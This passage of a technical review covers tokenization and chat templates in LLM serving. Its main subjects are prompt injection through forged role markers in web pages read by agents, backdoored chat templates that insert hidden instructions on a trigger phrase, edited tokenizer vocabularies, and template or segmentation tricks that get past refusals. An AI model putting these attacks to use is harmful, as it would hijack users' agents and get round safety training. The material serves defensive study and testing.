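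Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model acts on a reserved marker without reasoning, but needs to reason to infer from ordinary text that a new turn has begun. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern more weakly, with a gap of about 18 points with reasoning and 35 without. On GLM-4.5 the gap hardly changed, but splitting had already cut the attack's success to about 12%, so it could not fall much further.

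In the Split condition, the application and the tokenizer agree, since both treat the forged marker as content. Any advantage the forged markers still have over plain words comes from the model responding to a boundary that neither program recognised. That advantage was zero on Llama-3.1-8B but accounted for most of the attack's success on Qwen3-8B. Models also infer who is speaking from other cues, such as the style of the text, and splitting a marker does not affect those.

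### The vector at the marker

The identity gap could have come from a disturbance near the marker instead of from the reserved id, because the extra tokens began about 25 tokens before the first marker in the Matched condition but fell on the marker itself in Split. To test this, Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens next to the marker. Placing them just before it changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Placing them just after it had little effect on most other models but reduced the direct-harm gap on Llama-3.1-8B to 44 points, so position explains at most part of the Llama result.

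They then looked for the source of the effect inside the model's input. The researchers left the token sequence unchanged and swapped only the input vectors at the forged markers. They tried three replacements on 510 direct-harm cases:

| Vector at the markers | Llama-3.1-8B success | Qwen3-8B success |
|---|---|---|
| Original reserved vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
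| Vector of the most similar ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Vector of a different reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| *Split markers, for comparison* | 39.8% | 78.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B provides the clearest evidence, with success ranging from 58.4% to 98.4% when only one vector per marker changed. One ordinary token's vector worked as well as the reserved token's, so the effect depends on the vector and does not require the reserved id. On Qwen3-8B, reserved and split markers differed too little for the swaps to show much, although the two ordinary replacements did no better than splitting.

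Zhan and colleagues explain the results by how developers train chat models. In post-training, reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries, so their vectors can become a signal that a new speaker is giving instructions. This doesn't easily explain why the attack kept nearly all its strength when the replacement came from another reserved token. That token marks the end of a text on Qwen3-8B and a call to a built-in tool on Llama-3.1-8B, and neither normally opens a system or user message. The models may have learned a more general signal, such as that the words after a structural token matter.

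If training produces the signal, a base model that has only learned to predict text should lack it. A base model does not reliably end its turn, so the researchers could not count its tool calls. Instead, they compared logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit for the user's tool from the logit for the attacker's tool, which gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. They then measured how much higher this difference was with reserved markers than with split ones.

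| Model | Gap in base version | Gap in instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A gap of 0.68 means reserved markers roughly doubled the probability of the attacker's tool relative to the user's. The factor was about 2,500 for Qwen3-1.7B. Reserved markers increased the preference for the attacker's tool in all three instruction-tuned models but in none of the base models. This supports the explanation, although two of the three pairs are from one family and the size of the shift varies greatly.

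Post-training teaches a model to follow the markers that separate speakers. If the tokenizer gives a forged marker the same token as a genuine one, both have the same vector, so training the model to follow genuine markers more closely could also make forged ones more effective.

### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent checks only the model's next tool call. AgentDojo has an agent work through a whole task, and counts an attack only if the injected goal has been reached once the tools have run. Zhan and colleagues found gaps of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B on 409 pairs of user tasks and injected goals. They added Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B for a second set of tasks, where the gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task area. In six of those combinations, it was significant in every run.

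These gaps are smaller partly because fewer attacks succeeded. With reserved markers, the success rate in the second set ranged from 2.4% to 41.3%, and the gap cannot exceed that rate. In Llama-3.1-8B's banking tasks, the Matched attack succeeded in 19.1% of pairs and the Split attack in 6.7%, so the gap was only 12.4 points even though splitting prevented about two thirds of the successes. In Qwen3-32B's travel tasks, splitting prevented about nine tenths of them, lowering the success rate from 17.3% to 1.6%. It helped much less in Qwen3-8B's banking tasks, where the rate fell from 23.6% to 18.4%.

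### A conflicting result from Qwen3-8B

An earlier experiment found almost no effect from splitting markers. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, selected attacks on Qwen3-8B that succeeded with forged markers and failed without them. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets from the markers lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on particular special tokens.

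Zhan and colleagues reply that the measure was already at its ceiling. They repeated it on 209 of their own Qwen3-8B cases, selected in the same way, and the probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, close to the earlier result. With the original markers, it was above 99% in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When Qwen3-8B generated its answers freely, splitting the markers into characters lowered the attack success rate by 54 points on the full set of direct-harm cases.

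Case selection does not explain the conflict. When Zhan and colleagues restricted their main comparison to cases that met both earlier conditions, the direct-harm gap on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

The two measures also differ in whether the model can decline to call a tool, which may matter as much as the ceiling. In their repetition, Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening of a tool call and tested only which tool's name would come next, so the model could not reason first or decline. Yet most of Qwen3-8B's failures to follow the attacker, with the markers split and reasoning suppressed, were cases where it called no tool. A test that forces a call would miss those failures even without the ceiling.

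The repetition may also differ from the original, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure in one place as the probability of the target tool call and in another as the probability of the token that opens a call. If they measured only the opening token, their figure is weak evidence of which tool the model would choose.

Their own data suggest that the ids had some effect inside the model. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input when it computes the next token. After splitting, the average weight on the injected text fell from 10.82 to 6.22, while the weight on the user's request fell only from 6.87 to 5.67. Attention is an imperfect guide to what causes an output, but the change is hard to explain if Qwen3-8B treats the two encodings alike.

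Deng and colleagues were still partly right about Qwen3-8B. Its Split rate of 75.3% shows that tag-like text can produce most of an attack's effect. But it would be a mistake to generalise from this model to others, or to conclude from a probability near 100% that the reserved ids add nothing.

### Markers that the option misses

Turning on split_special_tokens puts the model in the Split condition for only some markers. A Hugging Face tokenizer labels each of its added tokens as special or not. The option splits the special ones and leaves the rest whole, without an error or warning. Developers usually label role markers as special, but they often don't label the tool-protocol tokens that mark where a tool call or result begins and ends. These tokens surround untrusted web pages in an agent's prompt.

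Zhan and colleagues audited the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers loaded without custom code. Many models share a tokenizer, so the sample contained only 67 distinct configurations. They encoded every added token with the option on and off, and recorded which ones stayed a single token. They then put the token's text inside a message and checked that this added the reserved id to a final prompt that would not otherwise contain it.

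In 33 of the 67 configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models, the option missed at least one tool-protocol token, counting the markers around a model's reasoning. It missed between 1 and 19 tokens in each affected configuration, with a median of 4. It missed 6 in Qwen3, 10 in GLM-4.5 and 13 in DeepSeek-V3.1, but none in Llama-3.1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Nameless Tokenization* audited a different sample of 256 tokenizers and found a similar result. With the option on, 56.6% of them still turned some text in a user's message into a reserved id.

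If the rail company ran Qwen3 with the option on, the station's page could no longer produce the reserved token that opens a system message, but it could still produce the one that ends a tool result. Zhan and colleagues tested a forged tool result built from only the tokens that the option misses. The identity gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points on the four models that declare such tokens. The forged tool result's success rates were 18 to 51 points lower than those of the forged system message. The option therefore blocks the more dangerous markers on these models but leaves a weaker attack possible through tool results, where outside text arrives.

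Encoders that treat trusted and untrusted text separately can split the missed tokens too. But an attacker who knows about such a defence can stop using the exact markers. Zhan and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker choose among alternatives that contain no reserved ids. The best of these succeeded in 70.4% to 92.2% of direct-harm cases across the four main models, against 72.0% to 98.0% with no defence. Splitting every marker reduced a prepared attacker's success by only 1.6 to 12.2 points. The gaps of 39 to 66 points on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B measure how much the standard attack gains from reserved ids, and overstate the protection an operator gets by removing those ids.

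### What a text log leaves out

An operator who suspects such an attack would probably check the logs first, but logs usually store text. If a marker reached the model as one reserved id in one request and as six ordinary ids in another, both sequences would decode to the same text, so the log wouldn't show which one the model received. On Llama-3.1-8B, a direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with one tokenization and 39.7% with the other.

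Running the logged text through the tokenizer again may not reproduce the tokens the model received. If the server encoded the untrusted page separately, with its markers split, the log would still contain the page as part of one long string. A tokenizer with default settings would convert the markers in that string to reserved ids, as Zhan and colleagues note, and the investigator would see a forged boundary that the model never received. If the server instead used default settings and the investigator's tokenizer splits markers, the investigator could miss a forged boundary that the model did receive.

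A reliable record has to include the token ids. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, interfaces modelled on OpenAI's have historically returned only strings. Since version 0.10.2, the vLLM server can also return the ids of the templated prompt and the model's reply. Its developers added this feature for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output and small tokenization differences can make training unstable. An investigator could use the same ids to tell whether a role marker was encoded as a reserved token or split into ordinary ones.

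Customers of a hosted model may not have this choice. Microsoft notes in the documentation for its Agent-lightning training software that OpenAI's public interface does not expose token ids. The lack of ids also makes published results harder to compare. On Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues measured success rates of 84.8% with a forged template and 20.4% with plain words. The corresponding rates in *ChatInject*, 65.9% and 10.7%, came through a hosted service whose tokenization outsiders cannot observe, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether the two teams' models received the same tokens.

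## Chat templates that differ between training and serving

During training, a developer converts many conversations into token ids in one format, and the model learns to respond to that format. During serving, other software, often written by different people, converts live conversations into ids. If the two conversions disagree, the model receives prompts unlike any in its training data. The model can process any sequence of valid ids, so it still produces text, and usually no program raises an error.

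### Missing newlines and extra tokens

hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, by the engineer Hamel Husain, works through a small example with the tokenizer of Mistral-7B-OpenOrca. The text is the word "Ok", a newline and the marker that opens a turn. Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning models, encodes the pieces separately and joins the lists of ids. Many servers join the pieces into one string first.

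| Program | Steps | Ids |
|---|---|---|
| Axolotl, in training | Encode "Ok" with its newline, encode the marker, join the ids | 6504, 13, 32001 |
| Server | Join the text, encode the whole string | 6504, 32001 |

Id 13 is the newline, which this tokenizer drops when the marker follows it in the same string. A developer who decodes the training ids and prints the server's string will see identical text. Decoding the server's ids reveals the missing newline, so Husain recommends decoding them just before they go to the model.

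Axolotl joins ids because developers often exclude parts of a conversation from the training signal and have to specify those parts by token. The same difference in method causes a second mismatch on Llama 2, whose instruction marker begins with a square bracket. Axolotl encodes the bracket as 518, and Hugging Face's template function encodes it as 29961. Each id prints as a plain bracket when decoded alone, so the space included in 518 appears only when the whole sequence is decoded. Husain does not measure how either mismatch affects the model's answers.

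Prompts can also gain a second start token when the template and the tokenizer each add one, though many models take only one. Callers of hf_chat_template, a Rust library, should switch off the tokenizer's start token when the template already writes one, according to its documentation. The developers of llama.cpp instead removed the duplicate by dropping start and end tokens from the template, according to a commit listed with the project's *Server tests*.

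A defence against forged role markers can also create a mismatch. The template engine in llama.cpp can label which parts of a rendered prompt came from a user, which lets the server split any markers inside them into ordinary tokens. But some templates put a space before each message so that the tokenizer merges it with the first word. With labelling on, the tokenizer encodes the space and the word separately, because the space comes from the template and the word comes from the user. Even a harmless message then starts with a different token from the one used in training.

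### Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM

The best-documented mismatch involves Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* (October 2025) describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the model's tool-calling results on vLLM. Given the 4,000 requests in Moonshot's benchmark, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own service, all valid. On vLLM 0.11.0 it made 248, of which 218 were valid. Most of the missing calls were replaced by ordinary text replies.

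The engineer then rendered the prompts outside the server with the tokenizer's template function and sent the finished text to a lower-level vLLM interface. Most of the failures disappeared. Since the weights had not changed, the main fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. Further debugging revealed three separate causes.

The add_generation_prompt option opens the assistant's turn at the end of the prompt, but vLLM dropped it without a warning when calling Kimi's template function. As a security measure, vLLM passes only options that a function lists by name, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the option explicitly, and an engineer submitted a change that lets vLLM pass standard options through a catch-all.

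**Empty message content.** Some earlier assistant messages contained a tool call and an empty string. vLLM converted the empty string to its standard form, a list with one text item, but the template could handle only strings. The template therefore wrote the list as code, including its brackets and quotation marks, into the prompt just before the tool call. Moonshot changed the template to check the content's type first.

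vLLM's output parser discarded some otherwise correct tool calls because the model had written their identifiers in the wrong format. Moonshot's format is `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, and the parser looked for the text after a full stop that wasn't there. According to Moonshot's engineers, the model was imitating malformed identifiers in earlier messages that came from other systems. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before they reach the model, and the engineers advised other operators to do the same. The vLLM engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser, which is closer to Postel's law.

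The repairs changed template files and server code but left the weights alone:

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The text of the vLLM account gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls after the repairs, but its results table gives 1,007 and 318. Moonshot later published the same figure of 1,007 valid calls.

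The remaining invalid calls were to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM's setup lacked, so Moonshot's perfect score measures the model and the constraint together. The difference also matters for tool permissions. If the rail company withdrew its ticket-buying tool partway through a conversation, the model might still call it, and a program outside the model would have to reject the call.

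Developers kept finding faults in the same parser. In November 2025, jscaldwell55 (2025), a vLLM contributor, fixed a fault that let special tokens leak into the model's reasoning text during streaming. A rewrite proposed for vLLM in March 2026 dealt with more leakage, repaired the streaming of arguments and raised a buffer limit from 8 to 512 kilobytes. The hosting company Groq changed its own parser so that a failed Kimi call returns an error, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*. The error lets an application retry a call that would otherwise have been lost without notice.

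### Comparing hosts of the same model

Moonshot published its benchmark as the *K2 Vendor Verifier* because companies that host Kimi K2 were getting noticeably different results. It gives each host two scores. Trigger similarity compares the requests on which the host's model called a tool with those on which Moonshot's did. If P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made, the score is

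F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The repaired vLLM and Moonshot AI's own service both called a tool on 1,086 requests. Only vLLM did on another 239, and only Moonshot's service did on another 188. That gives vLLM a precision of 81.96%, a recall of 85.24% and an F1 of 83.57%. Some disagreement is expected because the model picks its words partly at random. When Moonshot AI reran its own service, the average F1 was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. By this measure, which covers only whether a tool was called, the repaired vLLM was about as close to Moonshot's service as that service was to itself.

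The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose contents fit the declared format. In Moonshot's results from 15 November 2025, five of the 14 other entries for this version of Kimi K2 scored 100%, but six, including vLLM and SGLang, scored between 71% and 77%. If none of those six used constrained decoding, that would explain their similarly low scores, although Moonshot does not give a cause for each host.

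A host can do well on schema accuracy but badly on trigger similarity. All 1,042 of Groq's calls were valid, but its trigger similarity was 69.52%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. An operator who looked only at schema accuracy would miss the calls that the model never made or the parser lost.

Neither score identifies the faulty component. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI introduced a broader test alongside Kimi K2.6 and traced many anomalous benchmark results to wrong sampling settings, such as the one that controls randomness. The newer test checks those settings before running any benchmark. It also includes tasks with long outputs, which can expose faults in a server's memory cache or in compressed weights.

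### One template in several engines

Most chat templates are small programs written in Jinja, a templating language whose original engine is the Python library Jinja2. Many servers and applications do not run Python, so they use other engines. Hugging Face maintains one in JavaScript (*Jinja*) and one in Swift (*swift-jinja*). MiniJinja is an engine for Rust, and llama.cpp has its own in C++. Each engine parses and interprets templates separately, so the same template file can produce different prompts.

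Chat templates use a filter called tojson to write tool definitions into the prompt, and implementations of this filter can produce different JSON. The tests for mlxrs, a Rust library, describe an earlier version that left out the spaces Python puts after commas and colons. The model would have received {"city":"York"} instead of {"city": "York"}. Any JSON parser treats these as equal, but their characters differ and their token ids probably do too. The earlier version also rejected an indentation option that some tool templates use, which produced an error, unlike the missing spaces.

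Some templates insert the current date, which Python's version takes from the local clock. hf_chat_template can also use the local clock, but its simpler clock uses universal time, so its date can differ from Python's near midnight.

Other disagreements come from missing features. llama.cpp's *jinja : support ensure_ascii=true, string repetition and int/float self-filtering* added three features that the template for a model called Reka Edge needed, including string repetition and an option that makes the tojson filter output only plain ASCII characters. The first version of that option copied invalid bytes straight into the text, which the same change fixed. The *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, a community replacement for Qwen's official template, lists 25 fixes, some of them only for particular engines.

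Several projects use differential testing to catch these problems, with Python's output as the reference. The tests for Minja, another C++ engine, download the templates of listed models, render test conversations in Python and check that Minja produces exactly the same text. The tests in chat-bricks' *Verification & correctness* compare both the rendered text and the token ids with those from each model's official template. Each suite covers only the templates and conversations its developers chose, so a suite that always supplied message content as a string would not have caught Kimi's empty-message fault.

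toolcall-lint's *Tool-calling compatibility* tests whether tool names, arguments and results survive rendering at all. Its run of 19 August 2026 covered 20 model repositories, loaded 18 templates and found nine failures of required behaviour. Those figures come from Python alone, so they point to problems in the templates and not to disagreements between engines.

Some servers do not use the template in the model file. *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 4 31B on Ollama and found that the stored template returned the prompt unchanged. Ollama's built-in code added the role markers, so the server's version could have affected results. The study used two versions of Ollama, but the template text was identical in both, and five kinds of prompt produced the same token counts. The version change therefore probably did not explain the differences between the study's two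 sets of results, though most published data would not have included the server version.

### Tampering with template and tokenizer files

An attacker can alter a model's behaviour without touching its weights, because a template or tokenizer file can change what the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer settings and a template into one file. Volunteers often convert a developer's model to GGUF and republish it. By April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million such files.

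In one study, altered templates added a hidden system instruction when a chosen phrase appeared in the conversation. Without the phrase, they produced the same prompts as the originals. Across 18 models, an instruction to answer incorrectly lowered average factual accuracy from about 90% to 15%. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of cases with one Mistral model and 69% with gpt-oss-20b, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Filters on user messages and web pages offered no protection because the instruction came from the template. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

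Tokenizer files are open to similar changes. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* shows that an edited vocabulary can give a word the id of its opposite, so the model receives a different instruction from the one the application displays. An edit can also corrupt the output by making the tokenizer decode a correct id into the wrong word. A log that stores only text may show nothing unusual, which is another reason to record token ids.

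Operators can combine several defences:

- **Pinned versions.** The operator names an exact revision of the template and tokenizer, so a later change cannot arrive unnoticed. But a pin can also preserve a fault. vLLM's advice to Kimi K2 users was to move to templates newer than specific revisions.
- **Hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and changes if the file does. NVIDIA recommends checking integrity when the program runs, since an attacker may alter a cached copy after an earlier check.
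- **Comparison with the official template.** Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. It would reveal their added instructions, but it also flags the many legitimate changes that companies make. GGUF files carry no signatures that would link a template to its publisher.
- **Comparison of rendered ids.** The operator sends test conversations through both the live server and a trusted reference, then compares the token ids. This catches differences between engines and options that a file hash cannot detect.

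An operator needs to compare both token ids and template files. Comparing only the ids could miss a malicious template if none of the test conversations contained its trigger phrase, while comparing only the files would miss Kimi's dropped option, because the file was the official one.

### Lower accuracy and weaker safety

The Kimi K2 tests measured lost and malformed tool calls, not whether the model still refused harmful requests. Most evidence on accidental mismatches likewise covers performance rather than refusals. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) retrained Gemma-2-2B on 10,000 examples to use another model's template, and the model's score on a test of general answers fell from 41.2 to 28.8. The new training data may have caused part of that drop. Using the official format can also reduce performance. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that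 applying the chat template lowered maths accuracy on all six models tested.

Serving software can affect safety results, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from templates. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software shifted one model's maths accuracy by up to 16.6 percentage points and the success rate of attempts to bypass refusals by 8.9 points. The causes included default settings and small differences in arithmetic.

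More direct evidence comes from older models. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent 520 harmful requests with the correct template, with no role markers, and with ChatML markers in place of the model's own. The table shows the percentage of replies that a moderation model judged harmful.

| Model | Correct template | No markers | ChatML markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
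| Mistral | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |

Removing the markers weakened refusals in all four models. Using the wrong markers had a large effect only on Vicuna, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies with the wrong markers than with its own template. A missing template therefore appears to be a much greater safety risk than a wrong one, at least for these models.

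Adding a single space after the template can also make a model answer harmful requests. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report discovering this with Vicuna through an error in another experiment. On 100 harmful requests, the share answered rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B, but Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 reached only 3%. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a separate space token mostly appears before numbers. The researchers suggest that the extra space led models to start a numbered list instead of a refusal.

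Lin and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. Their manual check agreed with this method in 74 of 80 cases, but the method can fail badly when a mismatch breaks the model's output. Gu and colleagues sent the same 640 prompts to Gemma 4 31B with and without its template. Without it, about three quarters of the replies were degenerate, mostly the same words repeated. Phrase matching counted these replies as harmful because they contained no refusal, so the template appeared to change the result by 52.5 points. Moderation models also counted degenerate replies as harmful. Among replies without a template, 82% of those that Llama Guard 3 counted as successful attacks were degenerate. Jiang and colleagues used an earlier Llama Guard, so their figures may include some of this error.

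Deliberately using different templates for training and serving may help preserve a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken safety training, and *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that this happened to Llama 2-Chat with every template tested when fine-tuning and testing used the same one. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and found that refusals eroded faster when training used the chat format than when it didn't. It recommends leaving the chat template out of distillation and restoring it for serving, so that the new training disturbs the link between role markers and refusals less.

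## One text, many token sequences

Even with the right template and tokenizer, a model can receive different ids for the same text, because many token sequences decode to it. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary. If the vocabulary contained every substring, the text would therefore have

2^(n − 1)

segmentations. The word "cat" would have four:

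- cat
- c + at
- ca + t
- c + a + t

"Hello, world" has 12 characters, so it can be split into tokens in at most 2,048 ways. Real vocabularies contain only some substrings, so the actual number is lower. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds.

A tokenizer produces only one of a text's possible token sequences, called the canonical sequence, so models are normally trained only on canonical sequences. Yet a trained model sometimes assigns a noncanonical sequence a higher probability than the canonical one. For one Wikipedia passage, GPT-2 assigned the canonical sequence 2.7% of the passage's total probability, less than it assigned to each of three other sequences.

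### Recognising canonical sequences

Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, mathematically defined byte-pair encoding (BPE) as two common libraries apply it. Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, showed that a finite-state transducer, a machine with a fixed amount of memory that reads one string and writes another, can perform BPE. Its merges would seem to require a more powerful machine, because they nest like the rules of a context-free grammar and do not run from left to right. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (2024) builds a related machine that accepts only canonical token sequences. These sequences therefore form a regular language. Regular languages are the weakest class in the hierarchy that LangSec researchers use, and their equivalence is decidable.

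The simplest way to test a sequence without building such a machine is the round trip, which decodes the sequence, encodes the text again and compares the ids. Vieira and colleagues also proved that a sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical by itself, provided the vocabulary has no tokens that the tokenizer never produces. For example, the toy tokenizer has rules that build "th", "he" and "the". The sequence "t" + "he" + "n" fails at its first pair because the tokenizer encodes "the" as a single token, while "the" + "n" passes.

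Checking pairs is enough because a merge removes a boundary and no later step restores it. Suppose encoding the whole text merges across a boundary in the sequence. Before the first such merge, nothing outside the two neighbouring tokens has affected the text inside them. The tokenizer would therefore make the same merge if it encoded that pair alone, and the pair would fail the test.

Most deployed tokenizers complicate this by first cutting the text into chunks at spaces and punctuation, then merging only within each chunk. GPT-2's tokenizer joins two newlines into one token at the end of a text but keeps them separate when a word follows. Whether two separate newline tokens are canonical therefore depends on what comes next, so the pair test can reject a valid sequence. Vieira and colleagues added a short list of exceptions, which occasionally lets a noncanonical sequence through. The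 round trip handles chunks correctly, but it has to work on bytes, because an emoji can span several tokens and popular libraries silently drop or replace an incomplete emoji when decoding.

If a client sends token ids instead of text, a server can use either test to check that its own tokenizer would have produced them. A server can also block noncanonical sequences as the model generates. Blocking them slightly improved the predictions of every model Vieira and colleagues tried, although they did not measure the quality of the generated text. Cognetta and Okazaki combine the same restriction with a required output pattern, so that a model forced to write a certain tool name writes it in its canonical tokens.

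Operators can also check whether two tokenizers' merge rules split every text the same way. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure for this, which finds the shortest text on which the rules differ if they do. This is the kind of guarantee LangSec researchers want, but it covers only the merge rules, not chunking or reserved tokens.

Nidhögg also shows why an investigator shouldn't re-encode an excerpt on its own. If a tokenizer's only merge rule joins two spaces, four spaces become two tokens, and adding a space at the front shifts every later boundary. Under the merge rules of GPT-2 and Llama 3, applied without chunking, a change at the start of a text can shift boundaries any distance away.

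A failed test does not prove an attack, because the model's earlier replies may be noncanonical, and so are prompts in which the server has split forged role markers into ordinary tokens. A server that rejected every noncanonical sequence would reject some of the model's replies and undo one of its own defences, so it needs to know where each part of the prompt came from.

### How well models read unusual segmentations

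Models train on canonical sequences, so other sequences might confuse them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three instruction-tuned models and 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. They changed each prompt's tokens but not its text. In one condition they chose at random among all segmentations finer than the canonical one, and in the other they split the text into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

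| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher on ordinary text also handled unusual tokenizations better. However, scores fell much more than average on some tests. With random segmentation, Qwen's score fell only from 87.3% to 81.2% on school maths problems, but from 72.4% to 55.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to. OLMo's score fell from 85.4% to 48.4% on easy science questions.

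A model sometimes performs better on a non-canonical sequence. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes the tokens 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models responded to character-level prompts with garbled text, and most of the improvement came with supervised instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models mistake unusual segmentation for bad spelling. A base model would then continue the apparent misspellings, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the user's style. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 could both repeat more than 90% of words presented in unusual tokens, but both were near chance at telling a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a misspelled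 one in normal tokens.

The chat template appears essential to this. Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with and without a template and measured the share of common English words in its answers to character-level prompts. The share was 79% with the template and 7% without it. Besides showing who is speaking, role markers therefore seem to stop the model from imitating the text before them.

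Tuning on a narrow task can make a model less tolerant of non-canonical segmentation. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* describes a one-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on puzzles about the letters in words. Random segmentation reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. Varying the segmentation during tuning prevented most of this loss and did not lower accuracy on canonically segmented text.

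This tolerance makes chat systems more robust, because a stray boundary in an earlier message rarely does much harm. It also lets a model understand a request in a form that its safety training hardly covered. Developers write examples of refusals as text, and the tokenizer gives each one its canonical sequence. The model may therefore learn to understand other sequences more reliably than it learns to refuse them. Geh, Shao and Van Den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found in three models that changing only the segmentation of a harmful request could get past safety training. Someone who can send only text can't choose the token ids, but a caller can if the interface accepts ids directly, so the canonical test is worth running on such interfaces.

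### Retokenization drift

When an application stores replies as text, a model that wrote "penguin" as peng + uin may read it as p + enguin on the next turn. vLLM's developers, working with the team behind Microsoft's Agent Lightning, called this retokenization drift in October 2025.

In an ordinary chat the effect is probably small, because tuned models handle other segmentations well. Reinforcement learning depends more on the exact token ids. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the trainer makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. If the trainer has only the text, it re-encodes the attempt and may adjust tokens that the model never generated. Trainers can often correct for small differences between the generating model and the one in training by comparing their probabilities token by token. According to vLLM's account, that correction doesn't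 work here because the two token sequences don't line up.

Tool calls can drift too. A parser converts the model's call into a data object, and the template later writes the object back as text, perhaps with different spacing. Some parsers also repair broken JSON, so the training data contains a correct call where the model made a mistake, and training cannot correct the mistake. vLLM's account gives no measurements of how strongly drift destabilises training.

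The remedy is to keep the original token ids. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a training system for agents, reuses the ids of earlier replies in each new prompt and tokenizes only new messages. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), the server does all the tokenization. The agent sends ordinary messages, and the server stores the ids of every prompt and reply and overrides any ids that the agent supplies.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that restoring the original ids later can create a new error. Suppose the model writes "having" as h + aving, and the next prompt contains hav + ing. The model's second reply is a response to hav + ing. If the trainer then puts h + aving back into the record, the first reply is correct again, but the second now follows a prompt that the model never received. Agent Lightning v1.0 therefore joins two turns into one training sequence only if their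 ids match exactly. Otherwise it starts a new sequence, which repeats some computation.

Splitting an attempt can distort the scoring. Trainers often compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt earns 1 and another earns 0, the average is 1/2. But if drift has split the successful attempt into three sequences and the trainer averages over sequences, the average becomes 3/4. He et al. recommend averaging over whole attempts, so that these splits don't change the target.

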